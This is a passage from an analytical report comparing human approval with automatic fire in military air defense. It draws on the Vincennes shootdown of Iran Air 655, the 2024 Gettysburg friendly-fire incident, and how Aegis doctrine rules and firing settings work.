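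The unit tested had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance, so the additional oversight might have caught more of the errors with better-prepared operators. But the Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more training than the existing standard provided, so an ordinary unit would have had the same difficulty in combat. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

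By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not practiced.

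## Whether a person adds mistakes of their own: the Vincennes and the Gettysburg

Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 began when the computer misidentified an aircraft. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though its computers were tracking the plane accurately. Its Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian route, but several of the crew believed a fighter was diving toward them. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

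Under the break-even rule, a mistaken order like this counts against human approval, and one such order would have canceled the whole benefit of approval in the 2003 Patriot example.

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with data tapes from the ship's radar and computers.

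### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes was part of a US force escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Its captain, Will Rogers, had several reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Rogers had received intelligence warnings of an attack around the July 4 weekend. In April, during a day of fighting between the US and Iranian navies, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport, and one had kept closing on a US ship despite repeated warnings.

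After the attack on the Stark, commanders had also revised the rules of engagement to make clear that a ship did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In effect, this lowered the threshold for firing and made false engagements more likely.

On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired toward the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery sped toward the boats and opened fire at 6:43 GMT. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

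| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 | An aircraft at 900 feet with an IFF code that civilian planes can send | Labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same IFF code | An operator reported a military IFF code, and the crew began calling the aircraft an F-14 |
| 6:51 | 28 | 7,000 to 8,500 feet | The ship told its commander in Bahrain that it would fire at 20 miles; he agreed but told it to warn the aircraft first |
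| 6:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire and had a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 6:53:45 | 15 | Above 11,000 feet | A petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 6:54:05 | 12 | Above 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 6:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 feet | Two missiles left the ship |
| 6:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The gunfight went on throughout. One of the ship's guns jammed at 6:50, and an officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other one to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat center. Rogers kept his attention and his display on the boats and relied on the officer beside him, whom he considered his best in air defense, for the air picture.

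### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The first error concerned IFF. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, while Mode II is a military code. The airliner sent only Mode III, and the maker had never delivered an Airbus that could send Mode II. But the identification petty officer had a separate device that interrogated aircraft at a distance he set by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway, and for about 90 seconds the device kept interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The device displayed a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

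Aegis's own IFF record, which the computer tied to the aircraft's track, contained Mode III throughout, so the error came from a person using an awkward device. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the device follow whichever track the operator selected.

An officer then typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched. Those screens could show a label, a course and a speed, but not altitude. Everyone could therefore see the wrong identification, but to check whether the plane was climbing, they had to read the small text display on an individual console.

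The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the rest of the team, began to report that it was descending and speeding up. He repeated his warnings at every pause on the internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown the plane climbing. The officer advising Rogers could have seen the same on his console, but he passed the report on without checking it. That officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

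The adviser on the Vincennes trusted his colleagues over a display that was right. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much, as the Patriot crews did.

### Scenario fulfillment and its rivals

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so it asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They proposed "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation. In their account, the coordinator became convinced early on that the aircraft was an F-14. It was flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings, so he expected it to attack, which would probably mean descending. Under stress, his mind distorted the altitude data to fit what he expected. The coordinator also thought the officer in charge of his section was inexperienced and weak, so he took a leading role, and the rest of the team accepted his reports.

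The explanation is plausible but hard to test. The two specialists arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". He also suggested the simpler possibilities that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which listeners mistook for altitude, or might have swapped the two numbers when he read his screen. Nobody can check what the coordinator said, because the list of circuits the ship recorded does not include the internal one he was using.

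Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to the tapes, it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. The crew members may have seen a real altitude reading but misremembered when they saw it.

In her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) argued that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. She compared the recorded data with what the witnesses remembered and found support for Rogers's own explanation that the crew had confused two aircraft because of a change in track numbers.

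Fogarty's timeline contains some evidence for this. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the nearby frigate USS Sides numbered it 4131, and the ships' shared data network kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship assigned the unused number, 4474, to an American strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes then selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen data on an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, but it was flying at about 380.

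Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up on the network because no two aircraft had shared the airliner's number at the same time. The match in speed is suggestive, but the tapes show only that one brief selection and do not record what Rogers or his adviser selected on their own consoles. On either account, the computers had the right data and people attached the wrong data to the airliner.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, partly blamed the display. After visiting a mock-up of the ship's combat center, he thought that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended more work on the Aegis screen design, including a way to show whether a track was ascending or descending. Fogarty's call for a study of stress on warships started a research program whose experiments are discussed below.

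### Did the mistakes change the decision?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the computer's data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

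Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles weakens Crowe's argument. He already believed that the aircraft was an F-14, he had permission to fire, and his adviser urged him to do so. He waited because the ship's electronic sensors had not detected the signals he would have expected from a fighter. When he fired about a minute and a half later, they still had not detected those signals. The aircraft had come closer by then, but the most important new information was the false report that it was descending.

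Much of the other evidence fit an airliner as well as a fighter. The plane did not answer the ship's warnings, but a briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said of the military distress frequency that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers. The warnings also didn't make clear which plane they were for, and those on the military frequency addressed an Iranian fighter. Pointing a fire-control radar at the plane was no better a test, because airliners normally have no equipment to detect it.

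The aircraft's position also gave little information. It was just over 3 miles from the center of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but appeared as a single line on the screen in front of Rogers's adviser. Rogers thought the position suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the center line.

The crew's experience also made an airliner seem unlikely. Of the 150 radio challenges that ships in the force issued between June 2 and July 2, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in one week that July, so the crews left nearly all airliners unchallenged and radioed only a small group of suspicious aircraft.

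None of the 125 challenges had met a real attacker, since the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been in February. If those challenges were typical, the true share of attackers among challenged aircraft was very unlikely to be above about 1 in 40 (a 95% upper limit). At that rate, firing is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is at least about 40 times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft.

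The gunfight on July 3 made an attack more likely than on a typical day. But if missing an attack is five times as bad as a false engagement, a captain should fire only when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 6. To reach that threshold, the gunfight would have had to raise the chance about sevenfold from the top of the plausible range. Rogers may have believed that it had, particularly after the report that the aircraft was descending. A commander who counted the 290 lives would need an even higher chance to justify firing.

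### The captain's choices

Two of Rogers's earlier decisions made the error more likely. Before the ship reached the Gulf, he moved his best air-defense officer out of the post that normally ran the air picture and into the seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio calls to headquarters about both battles. His replacement had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist concluded that the change denied Rogers a second check on the reports he was getting.

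According to the data tapes, the new officer repeatedly pressed "engage" without first choosing a weapon, and each time the system prompted him to select one. Another operator pressed his own button more than 20 times while waiting for the officer to finish the sequence that would assign a radar to guide the missiles.

Rogers had also taken the Vincennes, an air-defense cruiser, into a gunfight, and it entered Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the boats. Crowe blamed Iran for starting the fight, and Fogarty found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement, which permitted pursuit as long as the boats remained a threat. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward him. But the fight took up most of the attention he could otherwise have given the aircraft.

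Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He recommended a letter of censure for the officer who had advised Rogers on the air threat, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the decision to take no action surprised many naval officers.

### The same aircraft on the Sides

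The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the airliner from 6:48. Its captain noticed that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He explained that the aircraft's course would not bring it close to his ship, it was emitting no suspicious signals, F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, and he had seen similar flights before.

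The captain of the Sides had heard the same false identification of the plane as an F-14 that Rogers had. Rogers had read intelligence that Iran might be adapting its fighters to carry bombs or anti-ship weapons, and he took "F-14" as a sign of attack. The captain of the Sides took it as a reason to doubt an attack, and he correctly judged that the plane was not a threat without correcting the identification.

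Some of his crew did correct it. Two men on the Sides recalled identifying the aircraft from its IFF code as a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for Iranian passenger flights across the Gulf. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's combat center, but he did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The Sides had been under Rogers's tactical command since about 6:51, but Fogarty's timeline lists no message to the Vincennes about these men's conclusion.

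A similar warning on the Vincennes had already gone unheeded. At 6:51 an officer behind Rogers saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him and went on with the surface battle.

Comparing the two ships does not show that a machine would have done better than Rogers, because people made the decision on both. The Sides was not firing at gunboats, and the airliner was crossing its path rather than heading straight for it, so the captain of the Sides had an easier decision.

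### What automatic fire would have needed

Aegis had correct data, but it might still have fired in an automatic mode. Its radar measured position, speed and altitude, but could not tell an Airbus from an F-14. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The system also listed the airliner as "unknown assumed enemy", because standing orders required ships to apply that label to every aircraft coming from Iran.

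Whether an automatic system would have fired therefore depends on the rules people had written for it. The table applies four possible rules to the recorded flight and to an F-14 that copied it.

| Automatic rule | Flight 655 | An F-14 flying the same way in order to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at any assumed enemy that ignores warnings and comes within 20 miles | Fires, about a minute and a half before Rogers did | Fires |
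| Fire only if it also sends a military IFF code | Holds fire | Holds fire if the pilot sends a civilian code or none |
| Fire only if it is also descending | Holds fire | Holds fire until it dives |
| Fire only if it is also flying faster than 1,150 knots | Holds fire | Holds fire |

The last rule uses a speed already in the ship's computer, where one active rule labeled very high aircraft flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots as enemies. None of the ship's automatic alerts went off during the engagement. But a rule that excludes slower aircraft would be nearly useless against ordinary fighters, since Iranian F-14s usually patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, about as fast as a climbing Airbus.

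A workable rule would have needed a reason to treat some aircraft from Iran as harmless. Altitude was the best candidate, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. A rule could also have used airline schedules, although a strict one would have failed because of the flight's 27-minute delay. Crowe's objection applies to all of these rules, because an attacker could send a civilian code or fly along an air corridor, and one that had climbed to 13,000 feet could still attack from 9 miles away. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes followed civilian routes. Before the shooting started, the officers writing the rule would have had to accept some risk of missing a disguised attacker.

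An automatic system following a sensible rule would probably have spared Flight 655. Under the standing orders of the time, it would have killed the passengers sooner than Rogers did. His judgment delayed the shot by a minute and a half, but the crew's identification of the aircraft got worse during that time.

### The Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on December 21, 2024 (December 22 in the Red Sea), it launched a missile at one that was coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two airmen saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it struck. About a minute later, the ship fired at the second jet. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine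 Corps Times.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The strike group had sent aircraft to attack the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defense, but according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it had taken no part in planning the mission. It had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group.

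As the jets returned, most of the ship's means of recognizing them were working badly. Link 16, the data network aircraft and ships use to share positions, had been out for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF system had repeatedly shown old information or failed to match replies to tracks. The group's radar plane had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's own radar coverage and that the combat center team was changing shifts.

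The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so they had reason to expect friendly aircraft to show up as friendly. Crew members also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the team concluded that they were cruise missiles. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

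The computer played a smaller part here than in the Patriot cases. According to published accounts, a machine failed to recognize friendly aircraft, and people decided that the unknown objects were missiles. It is unclear how much the jets' speed and course contributed, because the public version leaves out most of the technical detail.

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). (The War Zone quotes the phrase with "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) The investigators found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. They also thought the information available to the ship, taken together, pointed to friendly aircraft. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

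Other people could have intervened. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on an object that the group had labeled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty to oversee the fight, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. An immediate order could not have saved the first jet, but it might have stopped the second shot, which came within about a minute, and it would have protected the third jet if the crew had gone on firing.

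Investigators described the crew's silence as a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, repeatedly if necessary, when they think a superior is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists this lack of backup with too little joint training and weak cohesion in the group.

Automatic fire might not have done better with this equipment. It would have received the same faulty IFF data, and if it had been set to engage unknown objects approaching the carrier, it would have launched, probably earlier. If it had been set to require more evidence, it would have held fire, but the group was also facing real missiles that night. Since then the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has found that the IFF problem affected other ships. Those repairs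 help both crews and the automatic mode.

### When a pilot fires

Two cases from 2026 show how people perform when no automatic air-defense system chooses the target. On March 2, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, reportedly all shot down by one Kuwaiti F/A-18. If that is right, the fighter shot down more friendly aircraft in one incident than Patriot batteries did in the whole 2003 campaign.

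In the second, more recent case, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4 after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. Two days later, Central Command said the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. The findings are preliminary, and the investigation is continuing.

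We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft the same pilots met and recognized. The cases also don't show what information the pilots had, and a pilot who fires on a bad report from a ground controller has made a different mistake from one who misreads a radar. The cases do show that taking a computer out of the decision does not eliminate false engagements.

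### What the cases have in common

| | Tornado, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 | F/A-18s, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer held | Anti-radiation missile | A climbing aircraft of unknown type, assumed enemy | Unknown contacts |
| What people believed | Anti-radiation missile | A descending F-14 | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Why they expected a threat | Training to trust the system | Warnings of an attack, the gunfight and the Stark | Houthi attacks, and a belief that all friendly aircraft had landed |
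| Bad or missing data | IFF, and no link to headquarters | IFF device aimed at the wrong place; altitude missing from the main screens | IFF, Link 16 and reduced radar coverage |
| Who might have corrected them | Headquarters, through a slow radio relay | The adviser beside the captain, and crew on both ships | The watch team and the strike group's staff |

False expectations contributed to all three cases and did the most damage where the data were ambiguous. When a display labels an object "unknown", the crew has to decide what it is and tends to choose what it already expected. This is a real drawback of human control, because a computer is not influenced by a holiday weekend or by another ship's loss of 37 sailors the year before. But the same kind of knowledge helped the captain of the Sides, who remembered harmless flights, so removing it would also prevent some correct decisions.

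In the 2003 and 2024 cases, bad data would have misled an automatic mode about as much as it misled the crews. On the Vincennes, however, the computer's record was more accurate than what the crew believed. It is the only one of the three cases in which removing people from the decision might have prevented the deaths, and that would have required rules the Navy had not written.

On both cruisers, someone nearby knew or suspected the truth but either said it only once or told a person who did not act. Another approval step would not have fixed this, because the approver would have relied on the same reports. Rogers did ask his commander in Bahrain, who agreed to the shot but had no usable live data feed and could not check what the ship told him.

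Investigators usually emphasize time pressure in the Vincennes case, and Rogers did have little time. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft, and Crist put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. Rogers's deadline was also defensible, because the missile he feared most required the pilot to see the ship. Visibility was 8 to 10 miles, so an attacker would have become dangerous at about the distance where Rogers fired.

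The Vincennes launched its missiles four minutes after the false identification and three minutes after the warning about a commercial aircraft. Reading the altitude on the adviser's console would have taken a few seconds, but nobody did it because nobody doubted the report. On the Gettysburg, the faults in IFF and Link 16 went back weeks, so the captain could have learned about them and warned his operators long before any aircraft appeared.

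## Whether rules approved in advance keep both speed and judgment: Aegis

An automatic mode might have spared the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but only under rules that the Navy had not written. Aegis lets a ship's officers write such rules. If the captain approves them before a fight, the ship can fire within seconds at the targets they cover, without anyone approving each shot.

### How the rules work

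Under each rule, which the Navy calls a doctrine statement, the ship's computers take a specified action if a track's speed, altitude, bearing, range and identity fall within set limits. Some statements only control the radar or the label on a track. Others make the track eligible for semi-automatic or automatic engagement.

The fullest public account is in *Army of None* (2018) by Scharre, a former Pentagon official. He visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia, where the commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had a crew fire simulated missiles in each of the system's four settings.

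| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do to launch a missile | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Select the target, prepare the shot and fire | Under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Finish the preparation and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a deliberate action to fire | Not reported |
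| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires at any track that fits the rule | Nothing | A few seconds |

Despite its name, Auto SM requires approval for each shot. Only Auto-Special fires without approval, and the crew can still veto the shot. Officers can also assign different settings to different targets, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

Months before a ship deploys, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission and the local threats and proposes rules to the captain. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires one volume to help crews develop "ship doctrine" and to describe the system's limits in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the area would trigger one. Only the captain may activate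 a rule, unless written orders from the captain delegate that power to the tactical action officer, who runs the combat center during a watch.

The crew can stop a shot by leaving the rule inactive, vetoing the engagement, or pressing a button that destroys the missile in flight. They can also turn the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that cuts the electrical path to the weapons. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key in the safe position until Galluch ordered him to turn it, and turned it back right after the launch.

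So someone still had to act before Aegis could fire automatically. Patriot's standby order in 2003 created a similar step, but the officer who lifted it did not realize that doing so would fire a missile, whereas the Aegis crew knew what turning the key would do.

### What the seconds buy

Suppose the ship in the earlier example, which first detects a sea-skimming missile 28 km away, takes 45 seconds to fire in manual, 20 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special. These round figures fit the book's description of the demonstration.

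| Setting | Interception of a missile at 300 m/s | Interception of a missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10.9 km from the ship | None; the missile hits before the ship can fire |
| Semi-Auto | 16.5 km | 3.8 km |
| Auto-Special | 19.9 km | 10.9 km |

Auto-Special lets the ship engage the slower missile farther away, but the ship can defend itself against that missile in any setting. Against the faster missile, Semi-Auto leaves time for only one shot. The demonstration crew knew a target was coming and did not have to identify it. If identification added four seconds, a crew in Semi-Auto would lose that shot too.

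Galluch's main reason for using automatic fire was the number of targets. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles, but a watch team has only ten or twelve people, and they may also be directing fighters, fighting small boats and launching a helicopter. Ships therefore prepare one set of rules for ordinary conditions and another for saturation, when attackers arrive faster than people can handle them. One button can activate the whole set of saturation rules.

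### One rule and the aircraft it would catch

The Navy does not publish its doctrine statements, so the rule below is invented. Suppose a ship is near a hostile coast and the captain activates this instruction in Auto-Special:

**If a track is faster than 500 knots, lower than 500 feet, within 15 nautical miles, coming from the direction of the hostile coast, heading for the ship and not answering IFF, fire.**

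| Object | Does the ship fire? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile at 580 knots | Yes | Yes |
| Airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots | No | Yes |
| Friendly jet at 10,000 feet and 340 knots with a failed IFF | No | Yes |
| Friendly jet coming back from a strike at 400 feet and 520 knots with a failed IFF | Yes | No |
| Neutral country's fighter making a low, fast pass with its IFF off | Yes | No |
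| Attack drone at 100 knots | No | No |
| Ballistic missile diving from high altitude | No | No |

The direction condition does not protect the friendly jet, because a jet returning from a strike comes from the hostile coast. Raising the minimum speed to 600 knots would protect it, but the rule would then exclude the cruise missile as well. Cutting the range to 8 nautical miles would give the crew longer to recognize the jet, but leave about 50 seconds to stop a missile instead of 93.

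Designers can also add a rule that forbids firing. The land version of Phalanx automatically draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, according to Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. An operator quoted in the report said that a person also authorizes each target, although General Murray described the gun as firing without that step. The system can only protect friendly aircraft this way if it knows where they are, so a jet that has lost both its IFF and its data link would not get a sector.

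The simplest safeguard is to keep the rule switched off most of the time. Suppose a friendly jet matches the rule once every 1,000 hours. A ship that left the rule on for a six-month deployment would fire at about four friendly jets. If it turned the rule on only during 20 hours of attacks, it would fire at about one every 50 deployments. The real benefit would be smaller, because friendly jets are more likely to be in the air during an attack. The captain could switch the rule to Auto SM when friendly jets were due back, so that a person had to approve each shot.

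Galluch said a ship is "never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless it expects a fight. He said he had spent months in the Gulf with tested rules ready but none active.

### The Navy and the Army

Scharre's two works suggest why the same kind of automation might be safer with some operators than with others. In the CNAS report, effective control means operators can predict what a system will do and correct it in time when it goes wrong. Patriot crews in 2003 could often do neither. The report contrasts them with the Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. The Navy then introduced a strict inspection program and has not since lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubted that other parts of the military could copy this.

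*Army of None* argues that Aegis rules express the captain's intentions, whereas Patriot's automatic mode expressed those of engineers who had written its logic years earlier, which its operators might not fully understand. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he commanded one, while the person who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

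Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews get constant feedback because they use their system every day at sea, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. He said the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages them from making training harder. He described Navy leaders as "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on one visit and a few interviews. Galluch ran the school he was showing to a visitor, and Hawley's expertise was in Patriot. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training and command habits, because Patriot's software offered only a few modes while Aegis crews could write their own rules. The missions differed as well. Patriot batteries in 2003 operated beneath 41,000 coalition flights. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft flew near Aegis ships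 while automatic rules were active, so the two error rates cannot be compared.

The book's strongest evidence was that nearly 30 years had passed without another incident like the Vincennes. But Aegis ships did little shooting in those years, so that record is weak evidence of how their crews perform under fire. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, as saying that ships in the Red Sea had carried out far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50. Fourteen months after the first of those engagements, the Gettysburg shot down an American jet.

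The Navy shares some of the Army's weaknesses. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent software updates force crews to retrain and that scripted exercises can hide a loss of technical skill. Hawley makes a similar complaint about Patriot drills. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that it would be "a miracle" to keep the same combat team together from basic training through deployment. Scharre's comparison is a good reason to copy the Navy's practice of having experienced officers write, test and activate the rules, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes that practice prevents.

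### The Red Sea from October 2023

The best test of Aegis in combat began in October 2023, when the destroyer USS Carney started shooting down weapons that the Houthis had launched from Yemen. In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, said that ships had faced drones and anti-ship cruise and ballistic missiles, and that the Navy had used about $1 billion of munitions in roughly seven months. He judged that crews had performed as trained and systems as designed.

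Pyle set the requirements for these ships, so he had an interest in the verdict. But no Navy ship had been hit by January 2025, and a hit would have been hard to hide. How much this limits m, the share of real threats lost because of approval, depends on how many attackers were on course to hit a ship. If there were 100, the true share that gets through is probably below 3% (a 95% upper limit), but if there were only 20, it could be as high as 14%. Neither figure separates the effect of approval from the effect of interceptors missing, and neither counts attacks on the merchant ships the Navy was protecting.

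The former destroyer commander was less impressed than Pyle. He called it "lucky" that no ship had been hit, and said a radar failure, clutter or a misaligned gun could let a missile through.

#### Who approved the shots

The Navy has not said which setting its ships used in each engagement. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which makes the Aegis software, told The War Zone in 2021 that Aegis had always been able, in theory, to run fully autonomously, and that crews decided how much autonomy to use (*Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis*). He thought engagements were becoming so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". Instead, operators would see what the system was doing and stop it if they disagreed. Calabrese was promoting a product and spoke before the campaign, so this is a vendor's prediction, not a report of what crews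 did.

Officers describe much more human work. When an unknown object appears, the tactical action officer often does a "hook and look", selecting the track and working out what it is. Crews learn to check again because tracks can change. The former destroyer commander said this is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and harder still with missiles and drones among them.

Older training material also suggests that crews let the computers prepare but kept a person in the process. *Weapon Posture 1*, a surface warfare slide based on a 1994 Navy note, allows automatic engagement "at command discretion" but requires operators to take some action before anything can fire. *Battle Group Operations*, from the same slides, lists this posture for air defense in the Fifth Fleet, which covers the Middle East. Procedures may have changed a great deal since 1994.

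Crews could reasonably have used Auto-Special against missiles and approved shots at drones one by one, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

#### Clutter, swapped tracks and drones

An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that missiles are easy to identify because they come out of Yemen at a recognizable speed. "All these drones just act like airplanes," he said, and airplanes can be friendly or hostile. A rule based on speed and altitude would therefore work well against many missiles and badly against drones.

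The drones that are hardest to describe in a rule also leave the most time for a person to decide. A drone flying at 100 knots needs 12 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles. Fast missiles leave only seconds but are easier to describe. A friendly jet that is flying low and fast and has lost its IFF is a harder case, because it can look like a missile and leaves about as little time.

When a drone and a friendly jet fly at the same bearing and range, the radar or the crew can swap their tracks and give the jet the drone's label. Ships also share labels over the Link 16 network, where one ship can force a label on a track even if another disagrees. If a label is wrong, an automatic rule that relies on identity would act on the mistake.

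Clutter can also lead a crew to miss a real missile. Radars in the Red Sea often show "leaders", long streaks that look like an object approaching at 780 knots and then vanish. Sand, temperature and other local conditions affect the radar picture, so crews must adjust the system to each place. The former destroyer commander worried that people who delete false tracks all day "could end up dropping a missile". An automatic rule cannot fire at a track that an operator has deleted, so human error can still cause a missed threat even when firing is approved in advance.

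#### Changes between attacks

Pyle said that ships sent data on their engagements to the United States, where specialist instructors quickly assessed it. The instructors told each crew either to carry on or to adjust something before the next attack, and the Navy passed the lessons to ships about to deploy. Pyle also credited about $6 billion of training spending over ten years, which followed accidents at sea and problems during a series of attacks in the same waters in 2016.

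A captain can activate a prepared rule in seconds, but engineers normally need much longer to change the Aegis software. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who managed Aegis missile defense, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021 that the newest version then in service was getting two significant upgrades a year. Engineers tested each upgrade on land first so that a faulty one would not put a ship at risk.

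The Navy has not released the most useful evidence: the limits in its rules, how often ships rewrote them during the campaign, how often Auto-Special was active, how many false tracks fit an active rule, and what crews did about those tracks. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many mistakes the rules caused or prevented.

### Is this autonomy by another name?

Aegis in Auto-Special and Patriot in automatic mode both meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon, so critics can correctly object that advance approval still leaves them autonomous by definition. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had defenses with similar modes by 2016.

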